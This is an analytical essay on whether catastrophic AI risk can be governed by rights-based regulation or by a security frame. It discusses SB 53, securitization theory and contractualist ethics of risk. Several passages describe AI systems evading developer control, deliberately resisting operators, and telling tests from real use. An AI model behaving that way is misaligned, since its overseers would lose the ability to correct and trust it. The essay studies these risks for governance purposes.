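# Whether catastrophic AI risk can be governed within a rights-based regulatory frame

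## The question and the terms it uses

Much of the existing law on artificial intelligence (AI), especially in Europe, starts from the rights of the people whom AI systems affect. For example, a scoring model may discriminate against a loan applicant, or a camera system may intrude on the privacy of everyone who walks past it. A rights-based frame bases both the justification and the design of regulation on the state's duty to respect and protect the rights of identifiable people. A security frame justifies regulation by the need to protect a state, a population or humanity from a grave threat. The choice between them matters more now because AI systems may escape human control and people may use AI to kill on a large scale, two dangers that early rights-based rules for AI were not designed to address. Lawyers, political theorists and AI researchers disagree about whether rights-based regulation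 can cope with these dangers, and whether treating them as security matters improves or damages the supervision of AI.

### One danger, described twice

One possible risk is that an AI model could help a person with little training make a dangerous pathogen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports an international expert consensus that improving models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). However, in a 2025 laboratory trial, chatbots did not make novices more capable. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had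 often given wrong advice, whereas models from 2026 gave accurate advice more often. Better advice may not be enough for a novice to succeed in the lab, but it removes one reason to find the 2025 result reassuring.

One could describe this model as a threat to people's right to life, which is protected by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of experts that monitors how states apply the treaty, adopted *General comment No. 36* in 2018. The comment interprets the right as requiring states to protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private persons and companies. It also lists a duty to stop non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

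On this description the whole state is answerable, including its legislature, regulators and courts. A complainant must show that the threat was reasonably foreseeable and that the state failed to take reasonable measures against it, meaning measures that would not have burdened the state disproportionately. A state may be in breach even if nobody has died. When a death may have been unlawful, the state must hold an independent and transparent investigation, publish the findings with only the redactions that are absolutely necessary, and give the next of kin legal standing to take part.

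Those last guarantees apply mainly to deaths that have already happened. The comment is much less definite about what a state must publish about a model that might kill people next year. The Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* also reports that, while the committee was considering the text, several nuclear-armed states argued that the treaty did not cover weapons of mass destruction at all.

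If the same model is described as a threat to national security, it becomes the business of defence and intelligence agencies. The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) takes this approach to AI-assisted hacking, though not to pathogens. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count. A score above a threshold is sufficient, and nobody has to prove that the state neglected a duty. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a person who fears the model, or thinks the agency has misjudged it, can write to a legislator but has no claim under the order.

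A government could adopt either description without these arrangements. A parliament could pass a rights-based law with secret annexes, or give a security agency an inspector with the power to publish. But officials rarely create new institutions from scratch, so a government that calls the pathogen problem a security matter will probably assign it to agencies that already do security work, most of which is secret.

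### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills very many people or does comparable irreversible damage. "Very many" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have had to pick a number. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It treats a risk from such a model as catastrophic if the risk is foreseeable and material and the model would materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

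The incident must also take one of three forms. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Lawful federal government activity does not count, nor does harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

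The figure of 50 does not come from science. It was 100 in an earlier draft of the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York has since adopted the same definition as California in its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Researchers often use the term for far greater harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm, tens of thousands of times the Californian threshold.

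The gap affects what rights law can do. An incident that kills sixty people is comparable in scale to a ferry sinking or a factory explosion. The victims can be identified, their relatives can sue, and courts have long handled such cases. If several million people die, the courts may not be working. After an extinction, there would be no relatives left to sue. People who disagree about whether rights law can govern "catastrophic risk" may therefore agree about the law but have events of different sizes in mind.

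### Misuse and loss of control

Mass-casualty misuse means people using AI to cause many deaths, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. In Chin's classification, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from a human who intends harm and a model that works as designed, and the path to harm is fairly direct. That makes misuse the easier of the two dangers to fit into existing institutions, because there is a culprit, and police, prosecutors and security agencies know how to handle such cases.

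Loss of control, which can be sudden or gradual, means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct or stop. It can happen without a culprit, and experts do not agree on where it begins. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey by a large international group of experts, limits the term to systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared that definition with others and found no consensus. For instance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which, read literally,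 could cover many ordinary faults.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control rather than a single threshold. A deviation does some harm but falls short of a national-level event. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They worry that without such distinctions officials will raise false alarms over small failures and miss the early signs of large ones.

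Catastrophes can differ in speed as well as severity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very capable system causes an abrupt disaster, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. The literature has focused mostly on decisive catastrophes. Accumulative ones are harder to study, and Stix and colleagues left the slow disempowerment of humanity out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain.

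Loss of control can be sudden without a hostile machine, or gradual without human neglect. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists speed separately from the distinction between active loss, in which a system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives the example of many AI systems that compete for energy or money so quickly that they exhaust critical infrastructure before any human can intervene, although none of them set out to escape control. It proposes a remedy similar to a circuit breaker for that case, and an escalating response to a system that deliberately resists.

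It is hard to say how close any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found that capabilities which could undermine human control had improved in testing environments, and that some models could tell a test from real use. It also found too little evidence to determine whether such capabilities would lead to loss of control. This is a problem for every kind of regulator, because a court wants to know whether harm was foreseeable and a security agency wants a threshold, and the experts could not yet provide a reliable one.

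A gradual catastrophe is harder to legislate for than a sudden one. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so a slow erosion of human control would fall outside its definition however much damage it did in total. Yet rights lawyers already deal with many of the small disruptions in Kasirzadeh's account, such as surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. A rights-based regulator may be well placed to notice these individual harms but not to assess their combined effect, because complaints arrive one at a time. Security agencies watch for attackers and attacks, so they may miss both the individual harms and their combined effect.

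### Reason, method and legal instrument

The terms "rights-based", "risk-based" and "product safety" describe different aspects of regulation, and much confusion in this debate comes from treating them as names for rival kinds of law. A rights-based justification is a reason for regulating at all, namely that people have claims the state must respect and protect. A risk-based method distributes effort by imposing heavier duties where harm is more likely or would be worse. A product-safety instrument is a legal tool that requires a manufacturer to check its product against set requirements before selling it and allows public authorities to take a dangerous product off the market.

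One law can use all of them, as the EU AI Act does. It names the protection of fundamental rights among its aims, grades AI systems by risk, and borrows its checks from European product law. California's SB 53 uses a different mix. The legislature justified it by public safety and transparency, with little mention of rights, and the law's duties grow with the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue. It has no product-safety check, since no official approves a model before release. Large developers must instead write, publish and follow their own plan for managing catastrophic risk, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

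Combining risk-based and rights-based regulation can still cause friction. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi class the EU's earlier data protection regulation as rights-based and argue that the move towards risk has made the AI Act weaker at protecting human rights. This is plausible, because a risk-based regulator will tolerate some low-risk harm in order to concentrate elsewhere, even though the person who suffers that harm loses just as much of a right. However, the two laws differ in degree, since the data protection regulation itself requires a special assessment where data processing is likely to put people at high risk.

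Keeping reason, method and instrument apart also helps to identify where a law is at fault. If a model is dangerous while still inside the developer's laboratory, but the law has no effect until the developer puts the model on sale, the fault lies in the product-safety instrument. Replacing the rights justification with a security one would leave this gap unchanged. A duty to report on internal use, which SB 53 includes, would narrow it under either justification.

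### Who watches the developers, and who watches the watchers

Oversight means scrutiny by outsiders who have the power to correct what they find. Both developers and the public bodies that supervise them need it. Because people often use the word for both kinds of scrutiny, it is easy to miss that a reform could strengthen scrutiny of companies while weakening scrutiny of the state.

SB 53 gives California a good deal of new information about catastrophic AI risk but limits what the public can see. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and members of the public may report them too. The incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, and the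 legislature acknowledged in the text that it was limiting the public's right of access. Starting in 2027, outsiders will get only an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, so anyone who suspects that the Office has ignored a serious warning will have trouble finding out whether it did. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, although employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can bring their own cases. New York's law expressly rules out private lawsuits.

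California did not pass SB 53 as a security law, so secrecy of this kind does not depend on a security frame. Federal practice has a similar weakness. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST, the US standards agency, access to major new models before and after release, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, they did not provide for public transparency about the testing. A security frame may add a stronger reason to keep the public out and bring in agencies that courts and legislators already find difficult to examine.

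### Four positions and the evidence for them

Some people hold that existing rights law is enough if states and courts apply it fully. Others think catastrophic risk needs its own safety law, the approach California and New York have taken. Advocates of a security frame argue that only security institutions have the speed and power such dangers require. Their critics answer that the security frame does more harm than good because of the effects of securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

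These positions overlap. Someone can support a separate safety law because they distrust security agencies, or support one now while keeping a security response in reserve. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether a person can make a legal claim before any harm has occurred, how fast ordinary regulators can act, and what security agencies do with powers that few outsiders can check.

Different parts of the question require different kinds of evidence. Political and moral theory can test whether a position is coherent, for example whether it makes sense to say that a small chance of death violates anyone's rights, but it cannot predict how an agency will behave. Human rights judgments show what courts have been willing to demand of governments, mostly after something went wrong. The text and drafting history of the EU AI Act show what legislators kept and dropped when they tried to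 fit catastrophic risk into a law about rights and products, but not how the law will be enforced.

The histories of biosecurity, cybersecurity and climate policy are the best available guide to the effects of a security frame over decades, though pathogens, software flaws and carbon dioxide each differ from AI in ways that may matter. Survey experiments can isolate how a change of wording alters what people believe or support, but they provide little evidence about institutions. The most direct evidence comes from Britain and the United States, where governments have moved towards security-led oversight since 2025. Its main limitation is that it covers less than two years.

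## Securitization theory and what it predicts

Critics who expect a security frame to damage oversight usually rely on a theory about how security claims work. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose group became known as the Copenhagen School, set it out in 1998 in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars at the time disagreed about whether security should cover only war or also dangers such as poverty and environmental damage. Buzan and colleagues asked how any issue comes to be treated as a security issue. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional link between security and survival but applied it to five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum later argued for adding cybersecurity.

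### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization begins with a speaker whom others regard as entitled to talk about security, such as a president or a general. The speaker claims that something threatens the survival of the referent object, which is whatever the speaker wants to protect. It is usually a state, but it can be a culture, an economy or humanity. The speaker also claims that the danger is urgent and that ordinary procedures cannot deal with it.

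So far this is only an attempt, which the theory calls a securitizing move. It succeeds if the relevant audience accepts it, and measures that the audience would normally have refused then become legitimate. The speaker gains support for what the 1998 book calls "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

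The United States went through this process after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president presented terrorism as a threat to the nation, and Congress, one of the audiences that mattered, passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution among the act's results.

Stritzel (2007) describes the theory as combining speech, speaker and audience with a set of "facilitating conditions" that make some claims easier to accept than others. These include the speaker's authority and the nature of the danger, since a warning of invasion is more convincing when there are tanks at the border.

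Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that a securitizing claim succeeds by persuading people, whether or not the state's survival is in danger. A government can securitize a harmless minority, and warnings of a lethal danger can fail to persuade anyone. Showing that officials have securitized AI therefore does not show that they exaggerated the danger. Laboratory trials can help settle whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, while securitization theory is about what officials may do once people believe that it does.

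A security frame is also broader than securitization. A government can justify a law by citing a grave threat and still pass, enforce and review it in the usual way, much as California did with SB 53. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make this point about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which required developers of the largest models to report on training and test results. Drug companies and aircraft makers routinely face such requirements. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a scheme in which a government registered, monitored and controlled every AI system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. The theory's warnings apply most clearly to schemes like this.

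### Why Wæver preferred ordinary politics

Wæver generally favoured desecuritization, which means taking an issue out of emergency mode and returning it to ordinary debate and bargaining. One reason was that securitization can tempt people in power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite his 1993 warning that states may use it to expand their own power without justification.

Another reason was the habits that come with the language of security. According to Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, Wæver was responding to scholars who wanted to treat the environment, poverty and gender equality as security issues in order to raise their priority. He objected that the modern idea of national security had grown out of state sovereignty and the Cold War, and would bring "us-and-them" thinking into fields that had managed without it. A campaigner who calls flooding a security issue to get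 more money for flood defences may find that the defence ministry now runs the programme and that foreigners are seen as part of the problem.

Legal scholars have similar concerns. In *Climate Change and Global Security*, Martin (2022) notes that many writers associate securitization with greater executive power, suspended rights, secrecy and state violence. Cremer and Kemp's main historical example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war helped justify giving the US president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. It also justified unprecedented secrecy in the military and intelligence services, which in their view did little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

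Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for the wider pattern in which governments respond to disaster by reasserting their authority and hiding how they use it. In a study of natural disasters that they cite, more people died under executives that used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's severity and size. The finding counts against the assumption that emergency powers save lives, but it does not show that the powers caused the deaths, because governments that handle disasters badly may also be quicker to use them.

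Desecuritization helps only if ordinary politics can handle the problem. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, calls securitization dangerous but says it may be necessary to motivate action and international cooperation. The case for securitizing AI depends largely on whether regulators and courts could act in time without it. That is a factual question, which Wæver's general preference for desecuritization does not settle.

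### Threat, risk and normal politics

The original theory had no category between emergency and ordinary politics. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry tried to add one, with climate change in mind. Riskification means treating an issue as a lasting risk that people manage by precaution, without an enemy or an emergency. Corry distinguishes a threat, which directly causes harm, from a risk, which lies in the conditions that make harm possible. An army about to attack is a threat that can be defeated, whereas a city built on a flood plain faces a risk that needs attention for as long as people live there.

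Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a comparison by Rhinard and colleagues that sets both approaches beside normal politics:

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people describe the problem | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What they demand | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
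| What this permits | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |

An AI model that could help a novice make a pathogen can be treated as a threat, a risk, or a matter of normal politics. An official who treats it as a threat will look for the terrorist group or hostile state that might use it, and may want to keep test results secret from them. One who treats it as a risk will ask what makes misuse possible, such as DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders, and will want safety margins even if no plot is known. In normal politics, legislators would weigh the danger against the model's value to medical research and reach a compromise.

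Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing risks over identifying threats, as the more sustainable and cooperative approach. But riskification may be less moderate than it sounds, because a risk, unlike an emergency, may never end. Corry's article takes up the worry that the language of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers. Hobson and Corry see this tendency in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers worldwide surveillance to prevent the use of a civilisation-ending technology, even without a known enemy, because anyone might become a threat.

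The two approaches also mix in practice. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* finds that talk of climate apocalypse has rarely led to extraordinary measures and mostly produced piecemeal, technical risk management. Politicians who compare AI to nuclear war may therefore go on to set up a reporting scheme. To tell whether an issue has been securitized, one has to look at what governments did as well as what they said.

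### Speaking for humanity

Buzan and Wæver extended the theory in 2009 to macrosecuritization, which is securitization on behalf of a collective larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. Governments can present many smaller threats as parts of one threat on this scale, as they did with local conflicts during the Cold War. Buzan and Wæver also thought that states and civilisations last better as referent objects than humanity does, because having rivals strengthens a group's sense of belonging together and humanity has no outside rival.

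The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears used this idea to explain why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. In the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the great powers decide what happens because no world authority can speak and act for humanity's security. Within each power, people who want to protect humanity compete with those who want to protect the nation. The powers may be able to agree on extraordinary action if concern for humanity prevails, but if concern for the nation does, each comes to fear its rivals more than the common danger.

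Sears identified three factors that influence which side wins: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups have on the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He applied this account to atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

Atomic energy is the clearer failure. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control. In June 1946 the US delegate Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with these words. Baruch's plan would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in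 place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's account. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes President Truman as only half persuaded that extraordinary measures were needed and doubts that Stalin ever considered them. By the time the danger was widely recognised, governments had built their defences around the bomb and found it hard to give up. The failure was partial. As *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points out, states later agreed to limit nuclear testing and the spread of the weapons.

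The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, looks like a success for concern about humanity, and Sears counted biological weapons among the dangers on which the great powers had agreed. Belfield questions this because the Soviet Union violated the convention and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The agreement itself also has other explanations. Cross and Carus (2025) argue that biological weapons have had little military or strategic use, so governments may have given up something they did not much want. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that the United States closed its own programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. On that reading, a national calculation preceded the treaty. If states accepted the ban because the weapons were of little use to them, it is a poor precedent for restraint over AI, which promises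 wealth and military advantage and which major powers want very much.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far, and they blame something deeper than rivalry. They argue that leaders in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent conditions rather than emergencies that someone could end. Sears would have expected better relations between great powers to help a good deal, but they would help less if Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right.

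The historical cases are too few, and their success too open to dispute, to establish which of these explanations is right. They do support the more modest claim that a persuasive warning about humanity's survival is not enough to make rival powers cooperate.

### Objections to the theory

The theory emphasizes speech, so a researcher who looks only for dramatic speeches and emergency powers could miss how security agencies actually gain influence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells allow that an issue can also become a security matter through practice, when officials handle it as a threat. The National Security Agency's classified test for AI models greatly changes who can check the result, but it may not count as an exceptional measure because such work is routine for the agency.

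The audience is another weak point in the theory. If securitization succeeds when "the audience" accepts it, a researcher needs to know who the audience is and what counts as acceptance. For the Patriot Act, a researcher can count votes in Congress. For a secret testing programme, the audience might be a few ministers or a committee that meets in private, while the public never hears the argument. Without a clear rule for identifying the audience, a researcher can too easily decide afterwards that it agreed.

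Rita Floyd, another securitization scholar, rejects the presumption against exceptional measures and argues that they can be just. In 2011 Floyd proposed three conditions: an objective existential threat, a referent object that morally deserves protection, and a response appropriate to the threat. An objective threat, in the definition that E-International Relations quotes, endangers survival "regardless of whether anyone has realized this". Floyd's later work added tests, including a reasonable chance of success and a duty to end the measures when the threat has passed.

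Under these conditions, an oppressive regime could not justify emergency powers by its own survival, and a government could not keep them indefinitely. The requirement of an objective threat is hard to apply to AI because the evidence on loss of control was still inconclusive in early 2026. On a strict reading, Floyd's test would rule out exceptional measures against loss of control until better evidence arrived, which might be too late. If the test were relaxed to cover threats that are merely plausible, governments could claim exceptional powers on weak evidence.

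Hobson and Corry are more concerned with who gets to speak for humanity. They were responding to Sears, who proposed "existential security", a policy framework centred on human survival, and believed that putting the nation first could make threats to humanity worse. Hobson and Corry reply that changing the referent object from the nation to humanity may leave the methods of national security in place and extend them to the whole planet. They point out that powerful groups have often excluded people from "humanity" or "civilisation", and that treating everyone as a single threatened population hides differences in who creates the risks and who is exposed to them. They fear that a global security elite would act within existing hierarchies and present its own interests as everyone's.

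Sears had already conceded part of this. In a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes, Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted to having glossed over differences. Sears proposed a truly global discussion of which dangers should take priority.

Lewis-Jones, who writes about nuclear weapons, defends existential security on other grounds, arguing that a major nuclear war would destroy states along with everyone else, so national survival depends on humanity's survival whatever one thinks of the word "humanity". But Lewis-Jones also believes existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as their own national interest. That makes the proposal more realistic, but it leaves the strongest states to decide what humanity needs, which is close to what Hobson and Corry feared. Their objection concerns a possible outcome, not an observed one, and it is strongest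 against proposals that give a few states new powers and leave others no way to challenge them.

### What the theory predicts for AI

If the theory is right, dangers with a human enemy should be easier to securitize than dangers without one. Mass-casualty misuse involves terrorists, criminals or hostile states, while loss of control may have no culprit. Governments that adopt a security frame would therefore be likely to give misuse more staff, money and legal attention than loss of control, and to do so earlier.

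Officials may instead focus on misuse simply because the evidence for it is better. A fairer test of the theory would be whether they still neglect loss of control when the evidence for it improves. The theory also suggests that a system that deliberately resists its operators should attract more attention than a slow erosion of human control in which nobody intends harm, because such a system can be presented as an enemy.

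The theory also predicts that resources and secrecy will increase together. A claim that survival is at stake helps an agency obtain money and powers, and gives it a reason to withhold information. Secrecy alone would be weak evidence, since SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential without a security frame. It is better to compare the same institution before and after it takes on a security role. If its budget and access to models grow while it publishes less, that supports the theory. If it gains access and publishes as much as before, or if a legislature or court gains the power to check its work, that counts against the theory.

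In international politics, the theory predicts that national framing will crowd out global framing. As officials speak more of beating a rival, they should become less willing to share test results, warn other countries about incidents or accept limits that apply to everyone. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that this kind of competition could make states less cautious and, in an extreme case, lead one to attack another's data centres.

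But they also give reasons to expect exceptions. A country that screens DNA orders to protect its own people makes everyone a little safer, and one that guards its AI models against theft by a rival also keeps them from terrorists. They think the effect depends more on what a government describes as the threat than on whether it speaks for the nation or for humanity. National measures may spread and lead to cooperation if the government fears the technology, but are likely to work against cooperation if it fears losing a race. This version is easier to test than Sears's, because governments that all invoke national security can still differ in whether they name a dangerous capability or a foreign competitor as the threat.

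## Whether people can hold rights against a risk

Moral theory supplies an objection to the rights-based frame. A right protects a person from being wronged, but the harm in a catastrophic risk may never happen. A developer that releases a model with a small chance of helping a terrorist may harm nobody, and if the release does harm people, nobody could have named them in advance. It is unclear whether the developer violated anyone's rights and, if so, whose.

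### When a risk wrongs someone

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices. On several plausible accounts Beth wrongs Adam, but it is harder to say whether she harms him. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) examines the popular answer that the risk is itself a harm, which is why imposing it is wrong unless something outweighs it. If so, people could object to a reckless model release even if no attack followed.

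This leaves open how large the risk must be. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low the probability of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability were enough, nobody could drive a car in a town where other people live, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Setting a minimum probability would solve it, but Nozick pointed out that even stealing a penny violates someone's rights. If there is no lower limit on the size of the harm, it is hard to explain why there should be one on its likelihood.

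Another option is to let people impose risks as long as they compensate anyone whose rights they infringe. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) finds serious practical problems with both solutions, and thinks the paralysis problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless someone can justify a threshold. Compensation is especially weak for catastrophic risk, since no developer could pay for millions of deaths. Courts do use thresholds, such as whether a risk to life was "real and immediate", but their usefulness in law doesn't show that they are morally justified.

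The encyclopedia entry suggests a right against risk that other considerations can override, combined with a fair exchange of risks. Adam may expose Beth to the risks of his driving because Beth may do the same to him, and both benefit from roads. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) similarly tries to take account of the rights of people who impose risks as well as those who bear them. Frontier AI fits this model badly because a few companies expose everyone else to the risk, and hardly anyone can expose them to a similar one in return. The exchange could be fair only if the rest of the world gained enough in other ways, such as better medicine, and had some say in the terms.

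### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualism, the moral theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers a more systematic way to decide which risks are acceptable. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and one person's objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else more.

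Contractualism rules out aggregation, which means adding up many people's smaller burdens until they outweigh one person's larger burden. No number of mild headaches could justify leaving someone to die. This makes contractualism a natural theory for a rights-based frame, because it protects individuals from being sacrificed for the general good. But it also makes it hard to explain why saving more people is better. If a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or a single swimmer on another, each of the six has the same complaint against being left to drown. Some contractualists reply that the lone swimmer's claim balances one of the five, and the other four claims break the tie.

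When the outcome is uncertain, contractualists also have to decide whose complaint to consider. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint depends on the risk they bear before anyone knows what will happen. On the ex post view, it depends on the harm someone will suffer, even if nobody yet knows who.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with the case of a million children who will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children would probably die. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) applies Frick's reasoning to one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine gives Ann an expected value of 8 and the risky one 9.99.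 Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. On the ex post view, the safe vaccine should be chosen because the children who die have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

The standard objection to the ex post view is that it is too cautious. Someone will almost certainly die because a country allows air travel or builds bridges, so the view seems to forbid both. Some defenders respond by discounting a victim's complaint by the chance that anyone will suffer the harm. That helps when a death is unlikely, but not when a large population makes one almost certain.

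The standard objection to the ex ante view is that it gives too much weight to our ignorance about who the victim will be. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses a case in which one of 100 labourers is certain to step on a mine unless you remove it. Removing it would give you pneumonia, but the mine would do the victim ten times as much harm. The ex ante view discounts each labourer's complaint by their 1-in-100 chance of being the victim, which makes it a tenth as strong as yours, so you may leave the mine in place. On this view, if you knew who the victim would be, you would have to remove it. Rüger objects that this knowledge should make no difference.

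Scanlon worried instead that the ex ante view might allow a rule that picked a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments, since such a rule might be in everyone's interest beforehand. Frick replies that each step must be justifiable when someone takes it, and once the lottery has chosen a victim, that person faces near-certain harm and can object. Scanlon later accepted the ex ante view, but the dispute continues. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes it as a dilemma. If contractualists look at outcomes, they struggle to justify most public policy, and if they look only at expectations, their theory may turn into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

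### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative and assume a world population of 8 billion. If an attack kills 10,000 people at random, each person has a 1 in 800,000 chance of being among them. If the attack has only a 1% chance of happening, each person's risk of dying in it is 1 in 80 million.

| Illustrative danger | Risk of death to each person exposed | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
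|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of human extinction | 1 in 100 | 80 million | 1% |
| 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people at random worldwide | 1 in 80 million | 100 | 1% |
| 1% chance of an attack that kills everyone in a known town of 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% |
| A product that everyone uses, with a separate small risk for each user | 1 in 80 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

On the ex ante view, everyone has a strong complaint against the risk of extinction and almost none against the random attack. Each danger spreads its risk equally over the same 8 billion people, so each person's risk is exactly proportional to expected deaths. Cost-benefit analysis would therefore rank the two dangers in the same order, much as James feared, and the difference in complaints may not show that rights reasoning copes better with extinction than with mid-sized disasters.

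A better test is a known town whose residents each face a 1 in 100 risk of death. On the ex ante view, each resident has as strong a complaint as anyone facing the same risk from extinction, although the expected deaths are 800,000 times lower. The strength of a complaint depends on how concentrated the risk is on each person. On this view, a model that might help someone attack a particular town would be a very serious concern, while one that might help someone attack an unknown place would hardly matter.

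Ex post contractualists reply that a person who dies in the random attack loses as much as a person who dies in an extinction, so both complaints should be discounted only to 1%, the chance that anyone dies. This makes the random attack much harder to ignore, but it also means the strongest complaint against extinction is no stronger than the strongest complaint against the attack. To put extinction first, an ex post contractualist has to let the number of deaths count in some way, perhaps through the tie-breaking argument about the swimmers.

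The faulty product is almost certain to kill someone, so that person's complaint is hardly discounted. If a government could deal with only one of these dangers, a strict ex post contractualist would have to say that it should fix the product rather than reduce the 1% chance of extinction.

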